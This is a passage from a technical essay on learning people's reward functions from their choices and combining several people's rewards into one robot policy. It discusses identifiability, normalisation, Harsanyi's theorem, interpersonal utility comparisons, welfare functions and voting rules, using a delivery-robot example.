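A rule that needs only each person's ranking can therefore ignore everything except the last row.

### Consistency and scale

The scale factor is the hardest of these to determine because, as with single comparisons, choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap. Suppose Ana prefers route A to route B by 0.1 and has $\beta=10$, while Ben prefers B to A by 1 and has $\beta=1$. The product is 1 for both, so each picks their favourite about 73% of the time. Route B has the higher total utility by 0.9, but an owner who assumes the same $\beta$ for both people would conclude that the routes are tied.

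Longer demonstrations can't separate the scale of Ana's rewards from her $\beta$. Multiplying all her rewards by 10 and dividing her $\beta$ by 10 makes every $Q$ and $V$ ten times larger, but leaves $\beta Q$ and the probability of every action in every state unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the noise level to 1 and reading rewards in the resulting units. This is only a choice of units for one person, but applying it to both Ana and Ben assumes that they are equally consistent.

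The owner might try to measure $\beta$ separately, using a task with a known reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning from such tasks how people turn rewards into behaviour. The owner could, for example, offer a point for every parcel delivered within a minute and count the mistakes. But if Ben cares twice as much about a point as Ana does, the test again measures $\beta$ multiplied by how much each of them cares. The test also assumes people are as careful during it as they are at work.

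### Preferences or irrationality?

So far, we have assumed that people try to get what they want, even if they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without this assumption. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which covers everything that turns the reward into a policy, including biases and limited foresight. The learner already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs with $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because it can be combined with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. If any reward is possible, the robot also can't choose a policy that keeps its loss small under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the robot follows,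 some reward makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

A preference for simple explanations usually rescues a learner from results like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and concluded that simplicity isn't enough here. Three absurd pairs need hardly more code than $\pi$ itself:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that follows $\pi$ regardless
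- a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises immediate reward.

Running the planner on the reward produces $\pi$, so no pair can be much shorter than $\pi$, and these three are among the simplest. If $(p,R)$ fits, then so does the reversed pair $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ responds to a reward as $p$ would respond to its negative. The reversed pair is about as short as the original.

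In the building, these readings lead to different routes. Suppose the owner knows group Y's utilities and wants the route with the highest total utility. If the people in group X want A and occasionally slip, A has the highest total. If they take A purely out of habit and don't care about the route, only group Y's utilities count, and B has the highest total. If they reliably act against their own wishes, with utilities of −1, −0.7 and 0 for A, B and C and a $\beta$ of −5, the formula still predicts that they take A 81% of the time, but C has the highest total.

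Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, and this is a weaker part of the argument. They point out that the reasonable pair must specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and that the same person may change their mind. These points suggest that the reasonable pair is long, but they don't show that there is a shorter way to generate the same behaviour, since the behaviour itself may be just as complicated.

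The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its reversal would need only a slightly longer program. A preference for simplicity would then favour the reasonable pair only slightly, by an amount that depends on the programming language, and no observation could change the odds between the two. This matters for a robot because, if it acts on the reversed reward, it takes the route people like least. It would hardly matter in physics, because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for predicting.

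### Assumptions about rationality, and a second kind of feedback

The natural way to rule out both the habit and the reversal is to assume that people's choices follow the formula with a positive $\beta$. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs some *normative assumption* of this kind, which observation alone can't supply. They note that people routinely agree about what others want, and infer that people must already share such assumptions. Few owners would reject the assumption that people don't systematically act against their own wishes.

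The assumption that all mistakes are random is riskier. Someone who misses the turn into route A every time will appear to prefer B, and more runs will only make the owner more confident of this. A good fit doesn't rule out this error. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. Setting the reward to $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ always reproduces the policy. An owner who knows about a particular bias should include it in the model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues in which modelling people's systematic irrationality improved the inferred rewards.

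A second kind of feedback, such as the video comparisons suggested earlier, can expose some mistakes. Strictly speaking, this doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because picking a video is also behaviour, and a strange enough planner could produce that choice too. The owner has to assume that whatever spoils the steering doesn't also spoil the choice of video. That assumption seems reasonable for a delivery robot, and it is much weaker than assuming that all steering errors are random.

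Two kinds of feedback also show how much more consistent a person is in one than in the other. Suppose that someone steers along A rather than B 65% of the time but picks the video of A 82% of the time. The log-odds of choosing A are about 0.6 and 1.5, so if both reflect the same utilities, $\beta$ is about 2.5 times as high for videos as for steering. But $\beta$ could be 2 for steering and 5 for videos with a utility gap of 0.3, or 1 and 2.5 with a gap of 0.6. Combining the two sources removes an ambiguity only if at least one of them rules it out, and neither rules out a change in the scale of the utilities.

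### Observing the same goal under different conditions

A change in the building can reveal more. Given a person's policy, every reward function that fits it has the form

$$r(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $v$ can be any function of the state. A building with 100 states therefore leaves 100 numbers free. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a second expert removes this freedom. The second expert has the same reward function but acts under different transition probabilities, a different discount factor, or both. The formula must give the same reward for both experts, and this produces a set of linear equations in the two unknown functions $v^1$ and $v^2$.

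With $m$ actions and $|S|$ states, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1,$$

where $T^k_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in expert $k$'s environment. The rank can't reach $2|S|$, because no behaviour reveals the constant. If the environments are identical and only the discount factors differ, it is enough to look at how the actions' transition matrices differ from one another. Stacking the differences between the first action's matrix and each of the others must give a matrix of rank $|S|-1$.

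Take a building with just a corridor and a kitchen, where the robot can stay or switch. The difference between the two matrices is

$$T_{\text{stay}}-T_{\text{switch}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference has a rank of 1, which is what two states require, so two experts with different discount factors are enough. Now suppose the state also includes whether it is lunchtime, which the robot can't influence. There are then four states and the condition requires a rank of 3, but the difference has a rank of at most 2. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when the state contains a variable that changes independently of everything else. Someone may hate having the robot around at lunchtime, but the robot can't change when lunchtime comes, so we can't infer from their choices how bad lunchtime is as a whole. This doesn't affect which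 route has the highest total, but it can affect who counts as worst off.

Restricting the reward to a few features makes it easier to identify. If no combination of the features is constant, the restriction may even determine the reward's additive constant. But Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make the rank test misleading. For the delivery robot, a practical version would be to close a door for a week and record how each person steers around it. Closing the door would also test the model, because there are more equations than the rank requires. If no reward satisfies them all, either the person's goal has changed or they don't choose as the formula predicts.

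The two experts must share a reward function, so the owner can't combine someone from group X with someone from group Y. Even in the best case, behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward's scale, because Rolland and colleagues assume the noise level $1/\beta$ is known. If $1/\beta$, $r$, $v^1$ and $v^2$ are all doubled, the equations still hold.

### Selecting one reward by normalisation

If the building can't be changed, the owner can choose one member of the family by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does this with a *normalisation*, a condition that the reward must satisfy in every state:

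$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

The engineer picks the weights $\mu$ and the values $g$. For example, putting all the weight on waiting and setting $g$ to zero makes the reward for waiting zero in every state. The method first estimates the person's policy, which is an ordinary classification problem, and takes $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as a provisional reward. It then solves one linear equation for the amount of shaping that turns this into the only reward that satisfies the condition.

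The owner doesn't need this step to compare policies in the same building, because all the rewards in the family give the same differences in value. It matters when the layout changes. In this model the reward depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads, so the shaping relies on the old layout. If turning left used to lead to the kitchen, the learned reward may include a bonus for turning left that the robot would lose again on leaving the kitchen. Once the left turn leads elsewhere, the robot still gets the bonus but no longer loses it afterwards. The normalised reward is then right only if the condition was true of the person. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to compute confidence intervals for normalised rewards and policy values. These intervals account for limited data, but not for a false normalisation condition.

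The three routes show the effect of a normalisation when several people are involved. Suppose everyone has $\beta=5$ and the owner sets one route's reward to zero, with the noise level at 1.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, with C set to zero | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Group Y, with C set to zero | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group X, with A set to zero | 0 | −1.5 | −5.0 |
| Group Y, with A set to zero | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

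Both versions describe the same preferences for each group. The best route for the worst-off person is B in the first version and A in the second, so the answer depends on the convention. The total favours A over B by 1.5 in both versions. But if group Y's utilities were doubled and its $\beta$ halved, B would have the highest true total and the table would be unchanged.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this kind of normalisation to many people at once. They assume that everyone's policy combines a small number of shared patterns, which lets the method fill in what one person would do in places only others have visited. With 128 reward functions to learn, it ran up to 13 times faster than learning each one separately. They also assume that every person's true reward satisfies the same normalisation and that everyone has the same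 noise level, set to 1. They want to predict how each person will behave when conditions change, such as how commuters re-route when a train line closes, and those predictions don't require one commuter's reward values to be comparable with another's. An owner who adds the values up, or looks for the lowest, does need them to be comparable, but would get the same values whether group Y had a little at stake or a lot.

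## Putting different people's rewards on one scale

Even with a good estimate of each person's reward function, the owner can't simply add the five estimates, because each has its own scale. On the hidden scale of the example, route A has a total of 3.0 and B has 2.7, so A wins. If group Y's true utilities were $k$ times those in the table, A would still have 3.0, but B would have $2.1+0.6k$ and would win for any $k$ above 1.5. Nobody's choices would change if group Y's $\beta$ were also divided by $k$. The choices therefore can't determine $k$, and an owner who wants to use the total has to choose it on other grounds.

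### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

The best-known argument for using a total at all comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He derived the sum from assumptions about choices between *prospects*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the premises roughly as follows:

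- Each person's ranking of prospects obeys *expected utility theory*. One can give every outcome a number so that the person ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.
- The group's ranking of prospects obeys the same theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better for the group. This premise is called *ex-ante Pareto*.

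Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Their proof uses pieces of fruit, but the same steps work for deliveries. Suppose Ana and Ben can each get a fast, normal or slow delivery. On each person's scale, a fast delivery has utility 1 and a slow one has utility 0. Ana is indifferent between a normal delivery and a 60% chance of a fast one (with a slow one otherwise), so a normal delivery has utility 0.6 for her. For Ben, it has utility 0.3. The group's utility $W$ is scaled to be 1 when both get fast deliveries and 0 when both get slow ones.

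1. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both people get a normal delivery or both get a slow one. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the normal delivery, and the other's is slow. Each person has a 50% chance of a normal delivery either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good.
2. Because the group's scale also follows expected utility theory, $\tfrac12 W(\text{normal, normal})=\tfrac12 W(\text{normal, slow})+\tfrac12 W(\text{slow, normal})$, with Ana's delivery listed first.
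3. If Ben gets a slow delivery whatever happens, only Ana's outcome matters, and a normal delivery for her is as good as a 60% chance of a fast one. Therefore $W(\text{normal, slow})=0.6\,w$, where $w=W(\text{fast, slow})$. In the same way, $W(\text{slow, normal})=0.3\,v$, where $v=W(\text{slow, fast})$.
4. Putting these together gives $W(\text{normal, normal})=0.6\,w+0.3\,v$.

The weight $w$ is the value to the group of giving Ana the fast delivery and Ben the slow one. Setting it requires the comparison between people that the owner doesn't know how to make, and the premises don't determine it. One can always choose scales for Ana and Ben that make the weights equal, but choosing those scales involves the same comparison. Harsanyi accepted in his notes that value judgements could influence the weights, except to the extent that comparisons between people have an objective basis. The theorem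 also applies to one set of preferences at a time, so the weights could change whenever somebody's preferences do.

Each premise has critics. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise about the group's ranking. If giving Ana the only fast delivery is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better, yet many people would call the coin toss fairer. Others accept the theorem but doubt its significance, because the utilities come from choices about risk and may measure how people feel about gambling instead of how well off they are. This second objection matters more for the robot's owner, because a cautious person and a bold one could benefit equally from every route and still have different utilities.

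### Can anyone compare one person's gain with another's?

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first published in 1938, Lionel Robbins (1997) told of a Brahmin who rejected utilitarian arithmetic because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he knew of no observation that would prove him wrong. He concluded that economists who treat people as equally capable of satisfaction are making a value judgement that science can't establish. A Mises Wire commentary that argues for banning comparisons of utility between people from economics notes that Robbins didn't call them meaningless. He also thought that his disagreement with colleagues who accepted such comparisons made very little practical difference.

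Harsanyi thought that comparisons between people could rest on evidence. In his account, one can rank "being Ana with route A" against "being Ben with route B", as long as one imagines having that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, writes this *extended utility function* as

$$U_i(A)=V(A_i,R_i),$$

where $A_i$ is person $i$'s position in situation $A$ and $R_i$ lists the psychological characteristics that explain their tastes. Since $V$ represents general psychological laws, it is the same for everyone. People know little about $V$ and will often misjudge it, especially for someone from a very different background, but Harsanyi argued that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. His answer to someone like the Brahmin was that, if two people show no observable difference at all, assuming that one gets more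 satisfaction than the other goes against inductive logic. He admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether the admirers of an esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

Both men are partly right about the delivery robot. Choices alone can't reveal $k$, so Robbins is right about the robot's logs. But the owner knows other things, such as that group Y's desks are next to the corridor or that someone there gets migraines, and it would be odd to ignore them. These facts can show that $k$ is probably above 1 without showing whether it is above 1.5.

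Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing people's utilities using a unit from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If people choose almost at random between options they can barely tell apart, this unit gives much the same scale as assuming that everybody has the same $\beta$. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) makes that assumption in a method for group decisions. Edgeworth's unit supports the assumption only if people choose the worse option because they can't perceive a difference, not because they are careless.

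Amartya Sen proposed a position between full comparison and none, which he called *partial comparability*. His example was Nero, who enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can conclude that total welfare fell without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and the other Romans' suffering. Sen therefore allowed a range of exchange rates and accepted only the conclusions that hold for all of them. If the owner is confident that $k$ lies between 0.5 and 1.4, they can conclude that route A has the highest total. If $k$ could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5, they can rule out route C but can't rank A against B. This seems the most honest way to use rough evidence about desks and migraines, but it won't always produce a decision.

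### Three normalisations

An engineer who wants a decision every time can rescale everyone's utilities by the same recipe. With $m$ options on the list, three common recipes are

$$\text{range: }\frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i},\qquad \text{unit-sum: }\frac{u_i(x)}{\sum_{y}u_i(y)},\qquad \text{variance: }\frac{u_i(x)-\bar u_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1m\sum_y (u_i(y)-\bar u_i)^2}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the person's average utility over the list.

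*Range normalisation* sets each person's best option to 1 and their worst to 0, so moving one person from worst to best counts as much as doing the same for anyone else. Listing an option twice doesn't change the scaled utilities. *Unit-sum normalisation* is like giving everyone the same number of points to spread over the options. It requires non-negative utilities, and the result depends on where their zero is, so it's common to set each person's worst option to zero first. *Variance normalisation* uses the spread of utilities across all the options, while range normalisation uses only the two extremes. If people's utilities are statistically independent, variance normalisation also makes each person's utility equally correlated with the group total, which is one way of giving everyone the same influence.

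The recipes can disagree. Suppose two people have utilities of (1, 0.1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.9) for A, B and C.

| Total after normalisation | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | B |
| Unit-sum | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.47 | A |
| Variance | 0.00 | 0.22 | −0.22 | B |

The second person likes both B and C, so under unit-sum normalisation they must split their points between them. The first person puts almost all of their points on A, so A is chosen. Whether that is fair depends on what one thinks the points represent, and neither person's behaviour gives evidence about that.

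For the five people in the building, all three recipes favour B. They multiply group Y's utilities, relative to group X's, by between 3.3 and 3.4, more than the 1.5 required for B to come out ahead. But A has the higher total on the hidden scale, because group Y has less at stake. The gap between best and worst route is 0.3 for each member of group Y and 1.0 for each member of group X. Each recipe removes this difference, so their agreement is no evidence that B has the higher total on the hidden scale.

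The results of all three normalisations also depend on which options are on the list. If the owner strikes out route C, range normalisation gives group X 1 for A and 0 for B, and group Y the reverse. A then wins by 3 to 2, whereas B won by 4.1 to 3 with C on the list. The winner changes even though everyone prefers B to C. With only two options, range and variance normalisation both reduce to a majority vote. Under unit-sum normalisation, striking out C in the two-person example while keeping the zero points changes the winner from A to B.

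*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applies social choice theory to automatic control, points out that this makes range normalisation open to manipulation. Somebody can change the ranking of two options by altering how people evaluate a third. For a robot, it also isn't clear which options the list should contain. If it includes every possible policy, the bottom of each person's range may be a policy in which the robot rams their desk all day, and whoever has the most fragile desk loses influence over the choice of route. Unit-sum and variance normalisation also require deciding how much weight to give each of the infinitely many policies.

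### What the sum, the minimum and the product each require

The owner may be able to avoid some comparisons by choosing a different welfare function. The sum requires comparable differences in utility and the minimum requires comparable levels, but the *Nash welfare function*, named after the mathematician John Nash, requires neither. It multiplies people's gains over a fallback $x^\circ$:

$$W(x)=\prod_i \big(u_i(x)-u_i(x^\circ)\big).$$

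The fallback has to be worse for everybody than the options under consideration. In the building, the fallback could be having no robot, so that people fetch their own parcels. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every route, so the ranking stays the same.

| Welfare function | What the owner has to know | Changes that don't affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Whether one person's gain exceeds another's loss | The same positive factor for everyone, and a separate constant for each person |
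| Minimum | Who is worse off | The same increasing transformation for everyone |
| Product | How far each option improves on the fallback for each person, on that person's own scale | A separate positive factor and a separate constant for each person |

Hall and colleagues explain that, without any comparison between people, only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. One condition is that the ranking of two options depends only on how people evaluate those two. The product doesn't meet this condition, because its ranking also depends on the fallback, so the result doesn't apply to it.

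The Nash product suits choice data unusually well. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that person $i$ picks route A over the fallback equal $\beta_i$ times their gain from A. Multiplying these log-odds across people gives the Nash product times $\prod_i\beta_i$, and this factor is the same for every route. So the owner can rank the routes by the product without knowing anybody's $\beta$, as long as some of the questions compare a route with having no robot. The log-odds are hard to estimate when the fallback is so bad that people almost never choose it.

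The choice of fallback can still change the result. If, on the table's scale, having no robot is worth −0.1 to everyone, the product is 0.013 for A and 0.082 for B, so B wins. If it is worth −0.1 to group X but −1 to group Y, perhaps because group Y would have to carry parcels up the stairs, the product is 1.33 for A and 0.87 for B, so A wins. Group Y's preferences among the routes are the same in both cases, but when every route is a big improvement on having no robot, choosing B over A increases their gain by a much smaller proportion. Someone may well object that this gives less weight to people with a bad fallback, when they need more.

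An owner who can compare both differences and levels can also choose a rule between the sum and the minimum. Adachi and colleagues sort people's utilities from lowest to highest and add them up, giving each one a weight $\rho$ times that of the one before. When $\rho=1$ this rule is the sum, and as $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes the minimum. With the table's utilities, A wins if $\rho$ is above about 0.85 and B wins if it is lower. Since choices don't reveal levels, the method has to get them from its other assumptions.

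### Learning the welfare function from past decisions

If the owner can't say which welfare function is right, earlier decisions may reveal which one they have been using. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), search the family of *weighted power means*,

$$M(u;w,p)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Setting $p=1$ gives the weighted sum. The formula approaches a weighted product as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ goes to $-\infty$. A choice between utilities of (3, 0) and (1, 1) for two people shows the difference, because the sum favours the first and the minimum favours the second.

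In the building, if everyone has equal weight and the table's utilities are correct, A beats B when $p$ is above about 0.81, and B beats A when $p$ is between 0 and 0.81. A single past decision between two such routes therefore narrows down $p$. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, for $d$ people, the number of decisions needed to predict new ones well grows like $\log d$ if the weights are known and like $d\log d$ if they are unknown. If a fraction $q$ of the decisions are recorded wrongly at random, the number rises in proportion to $1/(1-2q)^2$, which is about 2.8 times as many for $q=0.2$. Fitting the model is difficult because the error doesn't vary smoothly towards a single best answer, but it becomes manageable if one fits the weights separately for each of several values of $p$. They tested the approach on simulated data and on data about a US nonprofit that distributes food, with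 utilities for 18 stakeholders.

The method assumes that everybody's utilities are known and positive. Nobody can observe them, but learned weights can compensate for a wrong scale. If group Y's utilities are recorded at half their true size, multiplying the group's weights by $2^p$ restores the same ranking of the routes. The past decisions used to learn the weights then determine how the groups' utilities are compared. But the weights no longer show whether the decision maker thought that group Y's gains were large or that its members mattered more, and a wrong zero point causes errors that the weights can't correct. The bigger worry is that the robot will inherit the biases of whoever made those decisions, such as a facilities manager who has always favoured the top floor.

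### Computing the best policy

Once the owner has a welfare function, the robot still needs a policy that maximises it. Hall and colleagues do this through *occupancy measures*. Let $d_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. These probabilities can't be negative, they have to match the starting distribution at $t=0$, and after that they have to satisfy

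$$\sum_a d_t(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,d_{t-1}(s',a'),$$

so that the robot can only be where its earlier actions took it. The conditions are linear, and the set of all solutions is the *occupancy polytope*, in which each point stands for a policy. Person $i$'s expected total reward is $U_i=\sum_t\sum_{s,a}d_t(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$, which is linear as well.

Maximising the sum of the $U_i$ is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. To maximise the minimum, one adds a variable $z$, requires $U_i\ge z$ for everyone, and maximises $z$. To maximise the product of the gains, one maximises the sum of their logarithms, which is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ is then $d_t(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $d_t(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$.

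With the minimum or the product, the owner also has to decide when to apply the welfare function. Hall and colleagues consider two people who have to get a task done twice. Whoever does it alone bears a cost of 10, while splitting it costs each of them 8. The aim is to keep the largest cost low, and there are four ways to measure it:

| Largest cost to either person | Expected cost, at each step | Actual cost, at each step | Expected total | Actual total |
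|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One person first, then the other | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss a coin for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The two single-step columns add the results for both steps, and the actual-cost columns average over the coin tosses. Splitting the task is best by one measure and worst by two others. An owner who thinks a fair chance is enough will use expected costs, while one who wants people to end up equal will use actual totals. With actual totals, the robot has to keep track of how much each person has already had, for instance by including everyone's running total in the state.

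These calculations assume that the robot follows one plan to the end. Many robots instead plan several steps ahead, take the first step, and then plan again. In a simulation of households sharing a power grid, Hall and colleagues found that this can undo the intended fairness. When the capacity of one line fell, a controller that minimised the largest cost planned to spread the burden across all households. After repeated replanning, the household with the heaviest load behind that line ended up worse off than under the sum. Compared with the sum, total cost was 13% higher when minimising the largest cost and 4% higher when using the product. A delivery robot that replans could likewise keep postponing a quiet afternoon planned for group Y.

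### Keeping conflicting rewards apart

Instead of combining two conflicting rewards into one, the robot could remain uncertain between them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study a robot with two conflicting estimates of a single person's reward. Alice says she wants avocado toast, for example, but her past behaviour suggests that she prefers cake. Adding the estimates would hide the conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a whole distribution of possible rewards:

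1. Draw a random share $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories in which each follows the first reward with probability $b$ and the second otherwise.
3. Use maximum-entropy IRL to find one reward that explains the whole set, and keep it as one sample.
4. Repeat with new values of $b$.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward that MIRD samples is no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two original rewards. In a simulated kitchen, the robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or toast. If one reward favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make the dough and stop until it knows more. The larger reward overwhelmed the smaller one less often with MIRD and a variant of it than with the other methods tested, including addition, although the robot occasionally did nothing. MIRD is useful when the rewards' scales are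 unreliable because it mixes the behaviours that the rewards lead to, so the size of a reward matters much less.

MIRD is better suited to combining two estimates of one person's wishes than to combining the wishes of two people. Alice can eventually tell the robot what she wants, but groups X and Y have no single true reward that the robot could discover by asking. MIRD can also miss a compromise. In another test, one reward gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta, which requires flour that hasn't been made into dough. MIRD accounts for only cake and toast, so the robot uses up the flour. If the two rewards belonged to two people, pasta would be the only dish that gave both of them something.

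The owner could instead keep the two groups' rewards separate and be uncertain only about $k$, but if they average over that uncertainty, the result can depend on which group's units they use. Suppose $k$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2.5. In group X's units, the average $k$ is 1.75, and B has the higher expected total, 3.15 against 3.0. In group Y's units, group X's utilities are multiplied by $1/k$, which is either 1 or 0.4. This factor averages 0.7, and A has the higher expected total, 2.10 against 2.07. The beliefs are the same in both calculations, so the owner would have to justify the choice of units before taking the average. Sen's method avoids this problem because it never averages over the exchange rates, but it leaves A and B unranked.

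## Voting on policies without a common scale

An owner who can't justify any exchange rate between the two groups can stop comparing gains and treat the choice of route as a vote. Rankings don't depend on the scale or zero point of anyone's utilities, so a rule that uses only rankings selects the same route whatever $k$ is. But rankings contain less information than utilities, and Arrow's theorem limits what any rule can do with them.

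### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow considered rules that turn everybody's ranking of the options into one ranking for the group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the properties he wanted such a rule to have:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer for every combination of individual rankings.
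- *Collective rationality*: the group's ranking covers all the options and has no cycles, so a group that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

With three or more options, the only rules that have all four properties are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always become the group's. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that Arrow's 1950 paper didn't include unanimity, which replaced two other conditions in the second edition of his book.

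Majority voting compares two options at a time, so it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but its results can form a cycle. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Rules that avoid the cycle can produce different winners. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B.

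The theorem shows that no rule works for all possible rankings, but the rankings in a particular building may still allow a good decision. With the routes in the order A, B, C, each of the five people likes a route less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*, and they never produce a majority cycle. But a robot's policies differ in many ways at once, so the owner can't expect to find such an order for them. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that avoiding dictatorships and similar concentrations of power generally means weakening IIA.

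### Three voting rules on three routes

*Plurality* counts first choices. *Pairwise majority* looks for an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. With three options, the *Borda count* gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. Group X ranks the routes A, B, C and group Y ranks them B, C, A, so the results are:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
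|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Head-to-head votes won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Plurality and pairwise majority pick A. Borda picks B because nobody ranks it last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five rankings, with colours instead of routes. It calls Borda's choice counterintuitive because three of the five people prefer another option to the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this tendency more favourably, as a preference for compromises over options that a narrow majority supports.

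Arrow's theorem does not rule out Borda, because Borda violates IIA. If group Y came to dislike C and ranked the routes B, A, C, nobody would have changed their mind about A and B, but A would now beat B by 8 points to 7. Borda does satisfy a weaker condition, given in the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, that lets the outcome depend on how many options each person ranks between A and B. That number is a crude substitute for strength of preference. Group Y actually ranks C between B and A, so Borda counts B as two places better than A for them, although they have less at stake than group X.

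Borda can therefore miss the option with the highest total utility, as it does here on the hidden scale. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives another example, where three options have Borda scores of 4, 2 and 3, and the one that scores 3 has the highest utility. An owner who knows only the rankings can't tell when this has happened.

### Policies as points in a polytope

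The owner could in principle rank every policy by each person's expected reward and apply one of these rules. But a robot with 243 states and 6 actions has $6^{243}$ (about $10^{189}$) policies that pick a single action in each state, and infinitely many more that randomise. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid listing policies by treating them as points in the occupancy polytope and measuring volumes.

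Their robot runs indefinitely, so $d(s,a)$ is now the share of all steps on which it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The shares add up to 1, and the robot must enter each state as often as it occupies it:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The solutions form the polytope $\mathcal O$. Person $i$'s average reward is $J_i(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$. Since this is linear, all the policies that the person considers equally good lie on a flat slice through the polytope, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. The person's *rank* for a policy is the share of the volume that is no better:

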